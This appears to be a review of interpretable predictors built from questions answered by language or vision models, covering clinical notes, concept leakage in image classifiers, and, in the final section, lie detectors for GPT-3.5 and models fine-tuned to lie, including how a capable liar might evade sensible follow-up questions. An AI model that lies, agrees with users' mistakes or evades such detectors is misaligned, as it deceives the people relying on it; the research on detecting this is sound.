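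CHiLL also has an example of the opposite problem, a correct answer with a bad weight. Flan-T5 correctly found consolidation, a solid-looking area of lung that often indicates pneumonia, but the final model counted it as evidence against pneumonia. The model still correctly predicted pneumonia because other features outweighed the mistake. Separating the answers from the weights helped the researchers locate the fault, which a single opaque prediction would have hidden. But they always needed the codes, the report or the radiologist's training, in addition to the list, to determine whether an answer or a weight was wrong.

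### Questions that restate the outcome

McInerney and colleagues warned against predicting death by asking "Is the patient at risk of death?" Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025) later did almost exactly this in *Paging Dr. GPT*, a study of 14,011 heart patients who had left hospital alive. GPT-4o-mini read each discharge summary and rated the patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health from 1 to 100. A logistic regression on these three ratings predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.829 for 70 features from the structured record.

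The researchers describe the method as transparent, and the final model is very simple. But its explanation for a high predicted risk of death is mainly that GPT-4o-mini rated the risk as high. That rating alone had an AUC of 0.82. More than 99% of patients received one of only eight ratings, and nothing in the model shows why one patient got a 70 and another a 75.

Anderson and colleagues read some of the notes to find out why the ratings helped. Adding the ratings raised the predicted risk most for patients whose notes discussed palliative care, an end to treatment or a refusal of invasive procedures. It lowered the risk most for patients who had often come through major surgery well. These topics would have made good questions because a doctor can quickly check, for example, whether a patient has refused invasive treatment, and the answer helps to explain the forecast.

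Anderson and colleagues began with specific questions about each organ system but settled on the three broad ones because these predicted equally well. This simplification is sensible if prediction is all that matters, but it removed the part of the model that a doctor could have checked. A developer who compares lists of questions only by their AUC will not notice this loss.

CHiLL has a milder version of the problem. With soft answers, adding the questions about chronic illness and life-threatening conditions raised the AUC for predicting death from 0.752 to 0.806, close to the 0.816 that Flan-T5 got by forecasting death directly. With hard answers, they added only 0.02. Judging a condition life-threatening is partly a forecast, so some of the improvement probably came from Flan-T5's own prediction of who would die.

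### Questions that a reader can check

As a remedy, McInerney and colleagues suggest asking, whenever possible, about things a reader can easily verify in the record. A reader can probably verify an enlarged heart this way, but not a risk of death, because it is a prediction. They add that even then, busy clinicians may confirm an answer hastily or let an unchecked answer influence them.

A language model can also answer a question wrong most of the time even when the question is easy to understand and has a definite answer. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested two Claude models on a national heart registry, for which trained hospital staff answer fixed questions about each patient. Two certified staff members answered 232 questions about 25 patients and agreed about 98% of the time before they settled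 their differences. The Claude models matched the agreed answers 89.6% of the time, but their accuracy depended heavily on the question.

| Question | Claude models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diabetes | 100% |
| Hypertension | 100% |
| Previous heart attack | 68% |
| Date and time of discharge | 60% |
| Date and time of arrival | 20% |
| Reason for the visit to the catheter lab | 12% |

Each figure is approximate because it is based on at most 25 patients. Still, few questions are more factual than when a patient arrived. It can be hard to answer because the ambulance handover, the triage note and the billing record may all give different times, which someone has to reconcile. The researchers told the models to decline when unsure, but the models declined only 1% of the time.

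A no is much harder to check than a yes. If a model answers that a patient has had a heart attack, it can quote the supporting sentence, which a doctor can read in seconds. To check a no, the doctor may have to search the whole record. In an earlier pilot by Matheson and colleagues, a typical question about medical history had 89 sources that might have contained the answer.

In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 language models whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 notes. The models often wrongly answered no. The better of the two Claude models found only 67% of the conditions that human readers had found, and 79% of its yes answers were correct. Current models may do better, since the newest Claude and GPT models in the study date from 2024.

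The same study suggests that a question feature depends on the answering model as well as the wording. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 VL 72B, two open models, had nearly the same overall score. But Llama found 79% of the conditions and 65% of its yes answers were correct, while Qwen found 62% and 81% of its yes answers were correct. A yes from Qwen is therefore stronger evidence than a yes from Llama, and a hospital that replaced one with the other would need to refit the weights. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which accuracy on one identically worded question ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models.

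In *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes*, Menezes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) had pairs of doctors judge GPT-4's answers to 14 questions about 56 notes. Both doctors agreed with 79% of the answers, and both disagreed with 10%. Of the 80 answers that both rejected, 47 involved a faulty or missing inference, 23 overlooked something the note stated outright, and 10 were hallucinations. Most of these errors involved inference, which supports the advice to ask about stated facts, although more than a quarter concerned stated facts.

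GPT-4 also sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. It could correctly classify a patient as ineligible for a hypothetical study but cite the lack of an obesity diagnosis, when the patient was actually ineligible because of age. If GPT-4 had answered only "no", an accuracy check would have counted the answer as correct.

Little is known about how much such errors harm the final prediction. In *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025), doctors defined features for predicting the return of prostate cancer and extracted them from the notes by hand. A language model then extracted the same features. The AUC was 0.771 with the doctors' values, 0.732 with the language model's and 0.691 with neither. This is the expected order, but only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, so the differences may be due to chance.

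### Letting a language model search for questions

A radiologist knows what to ask about an X-ray, but it is less obvious which facts in a discharge summary predict a return to hospital. Feng and colleagues designed BC-LLM to search for predictive questions. The user chooses the number of questions, K, before the search begins.

1. A language model reads each note and lists phrases that describe the patient, such as "diabetes". A regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome. The language model turns them into K starting questions and answers these for every patient.
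2. The program removes one question and selects a random half of the patients. In this half, another regression finds which phrases would add most to the remaining questions.
3. The language model sees these phrases, proposes about ten replacement questions and estimates how probable each is to be a good one. It then answers all of them for every patient.
4. The program draws one candidate, favouring those that predict well, and compares it with the removed question on the other half of the patients. It then decides at random which to keep, with odds that depend on the comparison.
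5. The program moves on to the next question and repeats the process, going through the whole list about five times.

In the simplest version, with one candidate at a time, the probability of accepting the new question is

min{1, p(y₂ | y₁, new list) / p(y₂ | y₁, old list)},

where y₁ stands for the outcomes in the half that guided the proposal and y₂ for those in the other half. If the new list makes the outcomes in y₂ more probable, the program always accepts it. If it makes them a third as probable, the program accepts it one time in three. Accepting a worse question now and then helps the search to escape from a mediocre list.

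Splitting the patients is clever because it avoids two problems. A language model given no data would propose many irrelevant questions. If it were given all the data, no new patients would be left to test its questions on, and the rule would accept every question.

The predictor combines the many lists of questions that the search produces. This gives a useful measure of uncertainty, because we can be more confident in a question that appears in most of the lists than in one that appears in only a few. But a predictor with K = 4 may use far more than four questions in total, so there is more to read.

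Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM at a hospital that already had a model for predicting the readmission of heart failure patients from laboratory results and other measurements. They added four questions about the clinical notes, trained the new model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but the improvement is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the new figure is 0.58 to 0.70. An AUC of 0.64 is also weak for deciding who needs extra care. Two other methods in which a language model chose the questions reached only 0.59.

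Feng and colleagues also compared BC-LLM with human labels, on the task of telling apart bird species of the same family in photographs. The language model wasn't told that the labels were species. BC-LLM's accuracy was 0.680, and that of a concept bottleneck model that chose from 312 features annotated by people was 0.658. The difference is well within the margin of error. The two models also used different questions, so the result can't show whether the language model answered any given question better than people would have. They suggest that BC-LLM may have benefited from considering questions that weren't among the 312.

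### What the convergence theorem covers

Feng and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the search settles on the best list of questions even if the language model's suggestions are often poor. They score a list c by

L(c) = max over θ of E[log p(Y | X, θ, c)],

where X is the note, Y is the outcome and θ stands for the weights of the final model. In words, L(c) measures how well the answers would predict the outcome, across all patients, if the final model had the best possible weights. As the number of patients grows, the share of time that a long search spends on the list with the highest score approaches 100%.

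The proof assumes that one list is clearly better than all the others, and that the language model always has some minimum chance of proposing a question that brings the search closer to that list. The theorem therefore holds even if many of the model's suggestions are bad, but it doesn't apply if the model never proposes the right question.

For interpretability, it matters more that L(c) is computed from the answering model's answers rather than the true ones. Suppose the model answers yes to "Does the patient have uncontrolled diabetes?" for every long and complicated note, and patients with such notes return to hospital more often. The question may then score well, and keeping it will be correct in the theorem's sense, but a doctor who reads the list will draw a false conclusion about diabetes.

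The theorem also doesn't rule out questions that restate the outcome. "Is the patient likely to come back?" might score higher than every specific question. Feng and colleagues instead try to prevent vague questions through instructions, and their sample prompt forbids questions without clearly defined answers. Even so, 59% of the lists in the readmission test included a question about whether the patient had a complex medical history, and two careful doctors could easily disagree on the answer.

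In a simulation, Feng and colleagues generated outcomes from five known facts about patients, such as smoking, drug use and unemployment. With 400 patients, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model that had been given the correct questions. This is good evidence that the search works when the notes state the relevant facts plainly, but weaker evidence about questions that call for clinical judgement, where the answers are more doubtful.

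### What clinicians noticed

Four clinicians rated the questions from the readmission test without knowing which method had produced each one. On a scale from 1 to 3, BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and those from the other methods averaged at most 2.1. The clinicians liked that some questions covered facts the hospital's tables rarely record, such as substance dependence, and that others suggested actions, such as scheduling follow-up appointments.

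Survey respondents rated how relevant each question was to a patient's risk of readmission. They saw the questions but not the language model's answers for any patient, so a question could receive a 3 even if the model answered it wrongly every time. The ratings are evidence that the search found sensible questions.

Clinicians contributed much more in a later project by largely the same group. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system in which clinicians and data scientists review the questions, weights and individual answers after each round of the search, then change the instructions or the data. One team used it to predict which children with head injuries had a traumatic brain injury, so that the others could avoid the radiation of a CT scan.

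The first list of five questions had an AUC of 0.92, which was suspiciously good. One question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, so the answer depended on how the doctor wrote as well as how the child was doing. Another was about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually learn of from the CT scan, the test the model was meant to help them decide on. The team found that many of the children had arrived from other hospitals with the diagnosis already in their notes. The question about bleeding in effect restated the outcome, so the team removed the patients who already had scan results.

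This is the best argument in medicine so far for a readable list. An opaque model with an AUC of 0.92 would have looked like a success, but a clinician who saw the words "brain bleed" knew at once that something was wrong. Noticing the problem didn't require finding an error in the language model's answers about bleeding, which may well have been accurate.

The team's next correction is more questionable. The second list gave a positive weight to a normal coma score, as if being fully conscious raised the risk. The team responded by accepting only questions whose weights had the direction that the language model predicted from medical knowledge. The next list looked more sensible, but the rule also removes a useful warning. In CHiLL, the researchers traced a weight with the wrong direction to a likely reporting habit. Rejecting such weights would have hidden the habit without fixing the data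 or the answers.

Reading the list also did not reveal that the third model performed much worse at one of the hospital's two campuses. Its AUC was 0.93 at one and 0.71 at the other, which the team discovered only by testing them separately. Giving the campuses equal weight in training raised the lower AUC to 0.80.

In another project, on kidney injury after surgery, the clinicians worried that colleagues would interpret vague questions differently, so the team added examples. "High-risk surgery", for instance, came to include major abdominal surgery and an expected blood loss of more than 500 mL. The AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but the team had also begun to consider medications, so the definitions may not explain the increase. On patients from a later period, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.76. The definitions are useful even if they don't improve prediction, because people checking an answer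 can use them to know what to look for.

Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians could eventually answer HACHI's questions themselves while seeing the patient, which would remove the language model from daily use. But the weights would still come from a language model's reading of notes. One of the final questions about head injuries is whether the note mentions a normal gait, and the answer was yes for only 56% of the children. Many of the others may have walked normally without anyone writing it down. A doctor who watched them walk would answer yes, and the score would give that answer the same weight as a written remark in the notes. The researchers have tested their models only on past records and say the models need testing on new patients before hospitals use them.

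## Image classifiers whose concepts are labelled by vision-language models

CHiLL's soft answers predicted deaths better than the diagnosis codes did, but the codes were too unreliable to show whether this was leakage. Photographs allow a cleaner test because some collections have human labels for every concept. Researchers can check whether a model's value for "gray breast" predicts a bird's species better than the true value does.

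The classifiers in this section are concept bottleneck models. In most of them, a vision-language model labels the training images, and a smaller network then learns to predict those labels from the image, a step that question-based predictors lack. The final model uses the smaller network's scores, so unwanted information can get in through the labels, the scores or both.

### Scores that carry more than their names

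The cause of the leak is easy to recognise when a gray head raises a bird's score for "gray breast", but in other cases it is not. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that had to separate odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and the classifier should have been right 50% of the time. With soft scores, it was right 69% of the time.

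The scores still differed slightly between images, because a network's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between yes and no. These differences correlated with the main dimension along which the images vary (−0.72 and −0.67), and that dimension alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The leak occurred even though the network had learned the two concepts without seeing the odd and even labels.

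Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another of their experiments, the outcome depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had concepts for only two. The true values of those two facts predict the outcome with an AUC of 0.875. When the researchers trained the concepts and the outcome together, the two soft scores reached an AUC of 0.999, because each also contained information about the third fact. Such scores also distorted the weights, making one concept look more important than it was.

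*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* describes the same problem in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one concept each. Models that learned the concept and the grade together had typical errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Sequential training, which teaches the concept first, gave errors much closer to these, though still slightly smaller for nine of the ten concepts, as one would expect from the experiment with digits.

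The same researchers used heat maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, and found that the score for a bird's wing pattern depended on the whole bird. Their photographs came from CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, and their labels were identical for every bird of a species, so a network could get them all right by recognising the species and ignoring the wing. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features? (2024)* points out that labels for individual images avoid this flaw, and cautions against concluding from CUB that bottlenecks can't learn concepts properly. That caution is fair for the heat map results, but joint training also caused leakage on the knee X-rays, which did have individual labels.

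### A definition

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B, and is zero if A reveals nothing about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it and Y the outcome. The concept leaks information about the outcome if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

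that is, if the model's value tells us more about the outcome than the true value does. A concept can also leak information about another concept, Cⱼ, in which case I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The gray head that raises the score for a gray breast is a leak of this kind, and it becomes a leak about the outcome if head colour helps to identify the species.

Suppose two species are equally common and neither has a gray breast. The true value of "gray breast" is then always 0, so it carries no information about the species. If the model always gives "gray breast" a score of 0.2 for the species with a gray head and 0.05 for the other, the score identifies the species and so carries one bit of information. Rounding both scores to 0 removes that information.

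The definition can miss some leaks because it compares total amounts of information. An answering model that often misjudges breasts may lose more information through its mistakes than it gains from heads, and the inequality then fails even though the answers contain information that they shouldn't. A stricter condition is I(Ĉᵢ; Y | Cᵢ) > 0, which means that the model's value carries information about the outcome beyond what the true value provides. With hard answers, this means that the errors depend on the outcome. Such errors also bias regressions, as the comparison with human annotators will show.

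Mutual information is difficult to estimate for soft scores, so researchers usually measure leakage indirectly.

### Machine labels against human labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared a bottleneck trained on human labels with four that relied on vision-language models, using three image datasets. CelebA has photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, and the task was to predict one of them, gender, from the other 39. Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes, and the task was to say whether a scene contained a red pill-shaped object. The third dataset, CUB, has 112 concepts.

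Two of the four classifiers, LaBo and LF-CBM, use CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. LaBo passes the scores straight to the final model, while LF-CBM trains a further layer to reproduce them. VLG-CBM takes its labels from Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a description. The researchers labelled the concepts for the fourth, which they call Naïve, by asking a small vision-language model, LLaVA-Phi3, a yes-or-no question about every concept in every training image.

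They measured leakage in four steps.

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the outcome, starting with the weakest.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the outcome, one from the human labels and one from the bottleneck's values. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's. (F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)
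3. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to the total number of concepts, k.
4. Replace negative gaps with zero, average the gaps, and divide by the largest average that was possible.

In symbols,

LEAK = (1/kZ) Σ max(gapₗ, 0), where Z = 1 − (average F1 with human labels).

For example, suppose there are three concepts, and the human labels give F1 scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 as the list grows, while the bottleneck's values give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 (the last is negative, so it is set to 0), and their average is 0.33. Dividing by Z, which is 0.5 here, gives a leakage of 0.67. The idea is that a few nearly irrelevant concepts shouldn't predict the outcome well, so if they do, their values must contain other information.

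| Bottleneck | CelebA F1 | CelebA leakage | Shapes3d F1 | Shapes3d leakage | CUB F1 | CUB leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Naïve (LLaVA) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM (CLIP) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

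With LLaVA's labels on CelebA, the predictor matched the F1 of the human-labelled one but had nearly the maximum leakage. But the prompt stated the image's class, which on CelebA is the person's gender, before asking about the concept. LLaVA's labels could therefore follow gender stereotypes whatever the photograph showed. The scores for "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were the most entangled with other concepts, which fits this explanation. The final model also used the soft scores of a network trained to imitate LLaVA's yes-or-no answers, not the answers themselves. For both reasons, the experiment doesn't show that yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model leak almost everything.

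The 0.99 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the row, because it implies an average F1 of at least 0.99 over all the partial lists, yet the full model reached only 0.95. It is safer to read the figure as "very high".

Human labels did not prevent leakage either. The bottleneck trained on them scored 0.41 on CelebA, about the same as LaBo, with "big lips" and "bald" apparently leaking the most. Here too the final model used soft scores, so accurate labels in training did not guarantee that the scores would contain only what the labels meant.

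The low leakage on CUB is less reassuring than it looks. The human labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a modest number of them is enough to identify the species. The bottleneck's values can hardly improve on that, which leaves almost nothing for the measure to detect. LF-CBM's leakage on CUB was only 0.01, even though its concepts were among the least accurate in the study.

It is uncertain how inaccurate the concepts were. Debole and colleagues report an average concept AUC for LF-CBM of 0.25 on CUB and 0.31 on Shapes3d, where it still predicted the outcome with an F1 of 0.96. They describe this as the ordinary AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, so 0.31 would mean that the scores usually rank images the wrong way round, which would be strange for so many concepts at once. If the figures were rescaled so that guessing gives 0, then 0.31 would correspond to an ordinary AUC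 of about 0.66, but they mention no rescaling. The order of the models is probably more trustworthy than the figures. On Shapes3d, the human-labelled bottleneck had a concept AUC of 0.99 and all the others were far lower, so LF-CBM's good predictions did not depend on good concepts.

The researchers also compared the machine labels directly with the human ones. Precision is roughly the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true labels that the model assigns.

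| Labelling model | CelebA precision / recall | Shapes3d precision / recall | CUB precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models labelled simple coloured shapes less accurately than bird plumage, perhaps because their training data included few computer-generated scenes. LLaVA's precision on birds may be partly due to the prompt, which stated the species. These models are small or old by now, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do. But the same models labelled one collection well and another very badly, so a developer can't assume that a model that answers well in one domain will answer well in another.

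### Shuffled and random concepts

A predictor that relies on the meaning of its concepts should fail when those concepts are wrong. Park (2026) tested this in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a truck might get the labels of a rose, and retraining each model. The shuffled labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but carry no information about the images they are attached to. Guessing is right 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

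The accuracy of a bottleneck with hard concepts fell to exactly 1%. LF-CBM, which uses continuous scores, was right 65.3% of the time even though its 892 concept names had become meaningless, compared with 64.8% with the correct labels. However, LF-CBM normally discards concepts that its network can't learn to predict well. Park had to switch off this filter because it would have removed every concept, so a developer who used LF-CBM as intended would have noticed that something was wrong.

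Park's other test is closer to what a user would do. It replaces the model's concept values with reference values, which should improve the prediction if the final model relies on their meaning. For the hard bottleneck, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% when all values were replaced. LF-CBM's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2% after only 50 corrections, and kept falling. Most of the promise of these models is that a person can correct them, and here correction did harm. (The reference values came from CLIP, so they were not true in any strict sense, but both models faced the same ones.)

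Meaningless concepts can work so well partly for a mathematical reason. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied bottlenecks that developers add to an image network after it has been trained. In these bottlenecks, each concept score is a weighted combination of the network's internal values. If those values vary in only m independent ways, m random combinations are generally enough to recover them all, just as two equations determine two unknowns. The final model can then in effect undo the bottleneck and use the network's original values. On CIFAR-100, random combinations did about as well as the same number of named concepts.

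Schmalwasser and colleagues also examined which labelling errors matter. Let δ(x) be the error in a concept's label for image x, and f(x) the network's internal values for that image. Training on the faulty labels still leads to the right concept if δ(x)f(x) averages to zero over all images, which happens when the errors are unrelated to what is in the image. This condition fails if a vision-language model labels an image as containing a boat whenever it detects water.

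The test used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. The last column of the table shows the results when the trained final model is replaced with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained final model | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
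| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Every trained final model was nearly perfect, so a developer who looked only at predictions could not have told the rows apart. The last column shows how often the correct rule gives the right answer when applied to the concept scores. The rule would work if the scores meant what their names say, but with Grounding DINO's labels it was right 4% of the time, barely better than guessing. The concept accuracy of 0.85 did little to reveal this problem, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that rarely reports a concept is usually right.

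Schmalwasser and colleagues propose choosing a labelling model by the correlation between labelling errors and internal values. Grounding DINO ranked best of the three by that criterion, although its concepts were the least usable under the correct rule. The correlation may help explain a failure, but the comparison with a correct rule is the better test when someone can write that rule down.

Despite such findings, researchers still evaluate concept bottlenecks mostly by the accuracy of their predictions, as Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) complain in *CBX-Bench*. They instead had people compare pairs of explanations for the same image. All three judges agreed on only 31.4% of the 900 comparisons. Such judges can object to a concept that isn't in the picture, but if a bird does have a black crown, they can't see what other information the score for "black crown" contains.

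### Correct answers from the wrong part of the picture

Apart from leakage, a score can also be right for the wrong reason. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. One existing model correctly detected a cat's leg, but the background was the part of the image that most influenced the score. When the model detected a lamp's shade, the most influential part was the stem.

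Their own model learns from images in which people have outlined the relevant part. They counted a concept as well located if a window around the most influential point touched the outlined region. On CUB, the model passed this test 98.4% of the time. Without training on the outlined regions, it passed only 17.8% of the time, while the accuracy of its species predictions went from 85.9% to 86.2%. Across six datasets, location scores fell by 35 to 81 points but the concept and final predictions changed little, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

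The window is large enough that a point just beside the beak can count as a hit, and even a perfect heat map doesn't prove that a score depends on the marked region. Yan and colleagues therefore also removed the relevant part of the image and compared the effect with that of removing another part of similar size. This tests more directly whether an answer is faithful to the question, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal values. Training the model on such removals made its scores fall further when the relevant part was missing.

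Outlines take a lot of work to draw, but the model needed few of them. When only 5% of the training images had concept labels and outlines, it still located concepts better than every earlier method tested.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that efforts to prevent leakage have gone too far. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales must either do badly or get the information some other way. In the notation above, an incomplete list means that I(Y; X | C) > 0, so the image X contains information about the outcome Y that the concepts C leave out and that a strict bottleneck discards.

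Restricting a classifier to named concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a leaky one, which had 500 extra unnamed inputs, identified 73.3%. Both models predicted the named concepts almost equally accurately. With suitable training, the leaky model also improved when a person corrected its concepts.

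On this view, leakage is benign if the additional information covers what the concept list omits and is separable from the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects a concept. To encourage this, the developer also trains the model to predict well after someone has set every concept to its true value. This training favours a final model that uses the concepts for what they mean and the additional information for everything else.

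There is some evidence that the special training works. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the leaky model with the five in the strict one. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the special training shared only 2.0 with the strict one. So the leaky model seems to have used the named concepts much as the strict one did.

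This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes correction useless, but a weaker defence of the claim that a person can read the whole model. The leaky model's extra accuracy came from 500 inputs that nobody can read, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that its explanations are partial. The paper also acknowledges the worry that leaked information will include spurious shortcuts, but does not try to rebut it, arguing that all neural networks have this problem.

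The argument suggests that question-based predictors should keep unnamed information in separate inputs. The leaky bird model does this, so a reader can see that the information exists and how much weight it gets. In a question-based predictor, the answer to "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" may also reflect how ill the patient sounds, and a single number under one label then combines both. A developer who wants the extra accuracy could add the language model's direct forecast as a separate input, labelled as a forecast, and keep the other questions narrow.

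### Hard answers from a model that never saw the outcome

Many question-based predictors record only yes-or-no answers from a model that hasn't been trained on the outcome. This prevents some of the leaks described above. Training can't push information about the outcome into the answers, as it did with the knee X-rays, or adjust them to make up for a missing question. The leak in the digit experiment also disappears, because an answer that is always no carries no information, however much the model's confidence varies. Averaging yes-or-no answers over several prompts or models, as Benara and colleagues did with stories, produces intermediate values again and can partly undo this protection.

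A hard, yes-or-no answer can still carry up to one bit of information, and 29 such answers have more than 500 million possible combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. A short list of concepts therefore limits leakage, and it is also easier to read.

The most important remaining leak is that the answering model can recognise the class and infer the feature from it. Suppose we ask "Is this person wearing a necktie?" about portraits cropped above the collar. Judging by what is visible, the correct answer is always no. If the model answers yes for 60% of the men and 5% of the women, a predictor using only this answer will get the person's gender right 77.5% of the time (with equal numbers of men and women). All of the predictor's success comes from leakage, even though the model gives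 hard yes-or-no answers and has had no training on the task. Debole and colleagues' prompt gave LLaVA the class in words, but a capable model can often recognise it from the picture.

More capable models may be more prone to answering from what they know about a bird's species instead of from the photograph, since they know more species and what each one normally looks like. CUB's labels can't reveal this, because they were assigned by species and so match the recalled answers. Telling recalled answers from observed ones requires labels for each individual photograph.

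Systematic confusions, such as boats with water, also remain after the switch to hard answers. Random errors may do more harm in a question-based predictor than in Schmalwasser and colleagues' test, because the predictor usually feeds each answer straight into the final model. In the test, a network learned from thousands of noisy labels and averaged out the noise, so its concepts were far more accurate than the labels.

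Information about the outcome can also enter the predictor when developers fit the weights or search for new questions, since both procedures favour answers that leak it. Comparing soft and hard answers can give a first warning. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft answers predict much better, the concepts may be the wrong ones for the task. The comparison can't detect the necktie problem, because the hard answers leak as well.

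The removal test is more useful for that, and it only requires querying the model again. A developer can cover the beak in a photograph, or delete the relevant sentence from a clinical note, and repeat the question. If the answer is still that the beak is curved, the model must have inferred it from the rest of the bird.

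## Questions put to a language model about its own answers

The question lists so far concern a text or a picture, so a person can check the answers against the text or picture. Some researchers instead question a language model about an answer it has just given, and use the replies to predict whether that answer was a lie or a mistake. They also use a fixed list of plain-language questions and a small linear model, but a person has no way to check many of the replies, such as the reply to "Are you able to understand emotions?" These predictors often work well, but experiments on them show that good predictions can reveal little about what the features mean.

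### Catching lies with unrelated questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They counted a false answer as a lie only if GPT-3.5 normally got the question right. After each suspected lie, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation before each one so that the replies couldn't influence one another. They then trained a logistic regression on about 1,800 examples to separate lies from honest answers.

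Of the 48 questions, 24 concern lying or the previous statement ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 test simple facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless. One meaningless question is whether blob fish can dance ballet under fried cucumbers. The researchers also tried asking "Did you just lie?", but GPT-3.5 never answered that it had.

They trained a separate detector on each kind of question, always using lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction, and then tested it in other settings without retraining. The table gives the AUC with soft answers, followed by the AUC with hard answers in brackets. (The soft answers here are differences between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".)

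| Test | Questions about lying | Factual questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar lies by GPT-3.5 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.98) |
| Lies about one topic only | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.71 (0.68) | 0.99 (0.55) |
| Lies that serve a goal | 0.85 (0.71) | 0.64 (0.53) | 0.81 (0.62) |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 0.73 (0.46) | 0.77 (0.44) | 0.53 (0.57) |
| Other models told to lie | 0.91 (0.82) | 0.77 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.78) |
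| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.87 (0.88) | 0.97 (0.89) | 0.92 (0.85) |

Ambiguous questions did nearly as well as meaningful ones in several of these tests. For lies about one topic, they reached 0.99 with soft answers but only 0.55 with hard ones. GPT-3.5 must have given much the same yes-or-no replies whether or not it had lied, and the useful information was in small changes in probability.

With all 48 questions and hard answers, the detector transferred unevenly to other models. Its AUC was at least 0.87 for four versions of LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model that the researchers had trained to lie, but 0.46 for a fifth. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that they don't understand why ambiguous questions work across models. They still see an advantage in these questions, because a more capable liar could answer sensible questions as if it hadn't lied but would struggle to work out how to do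 the same with nonsensical ones.

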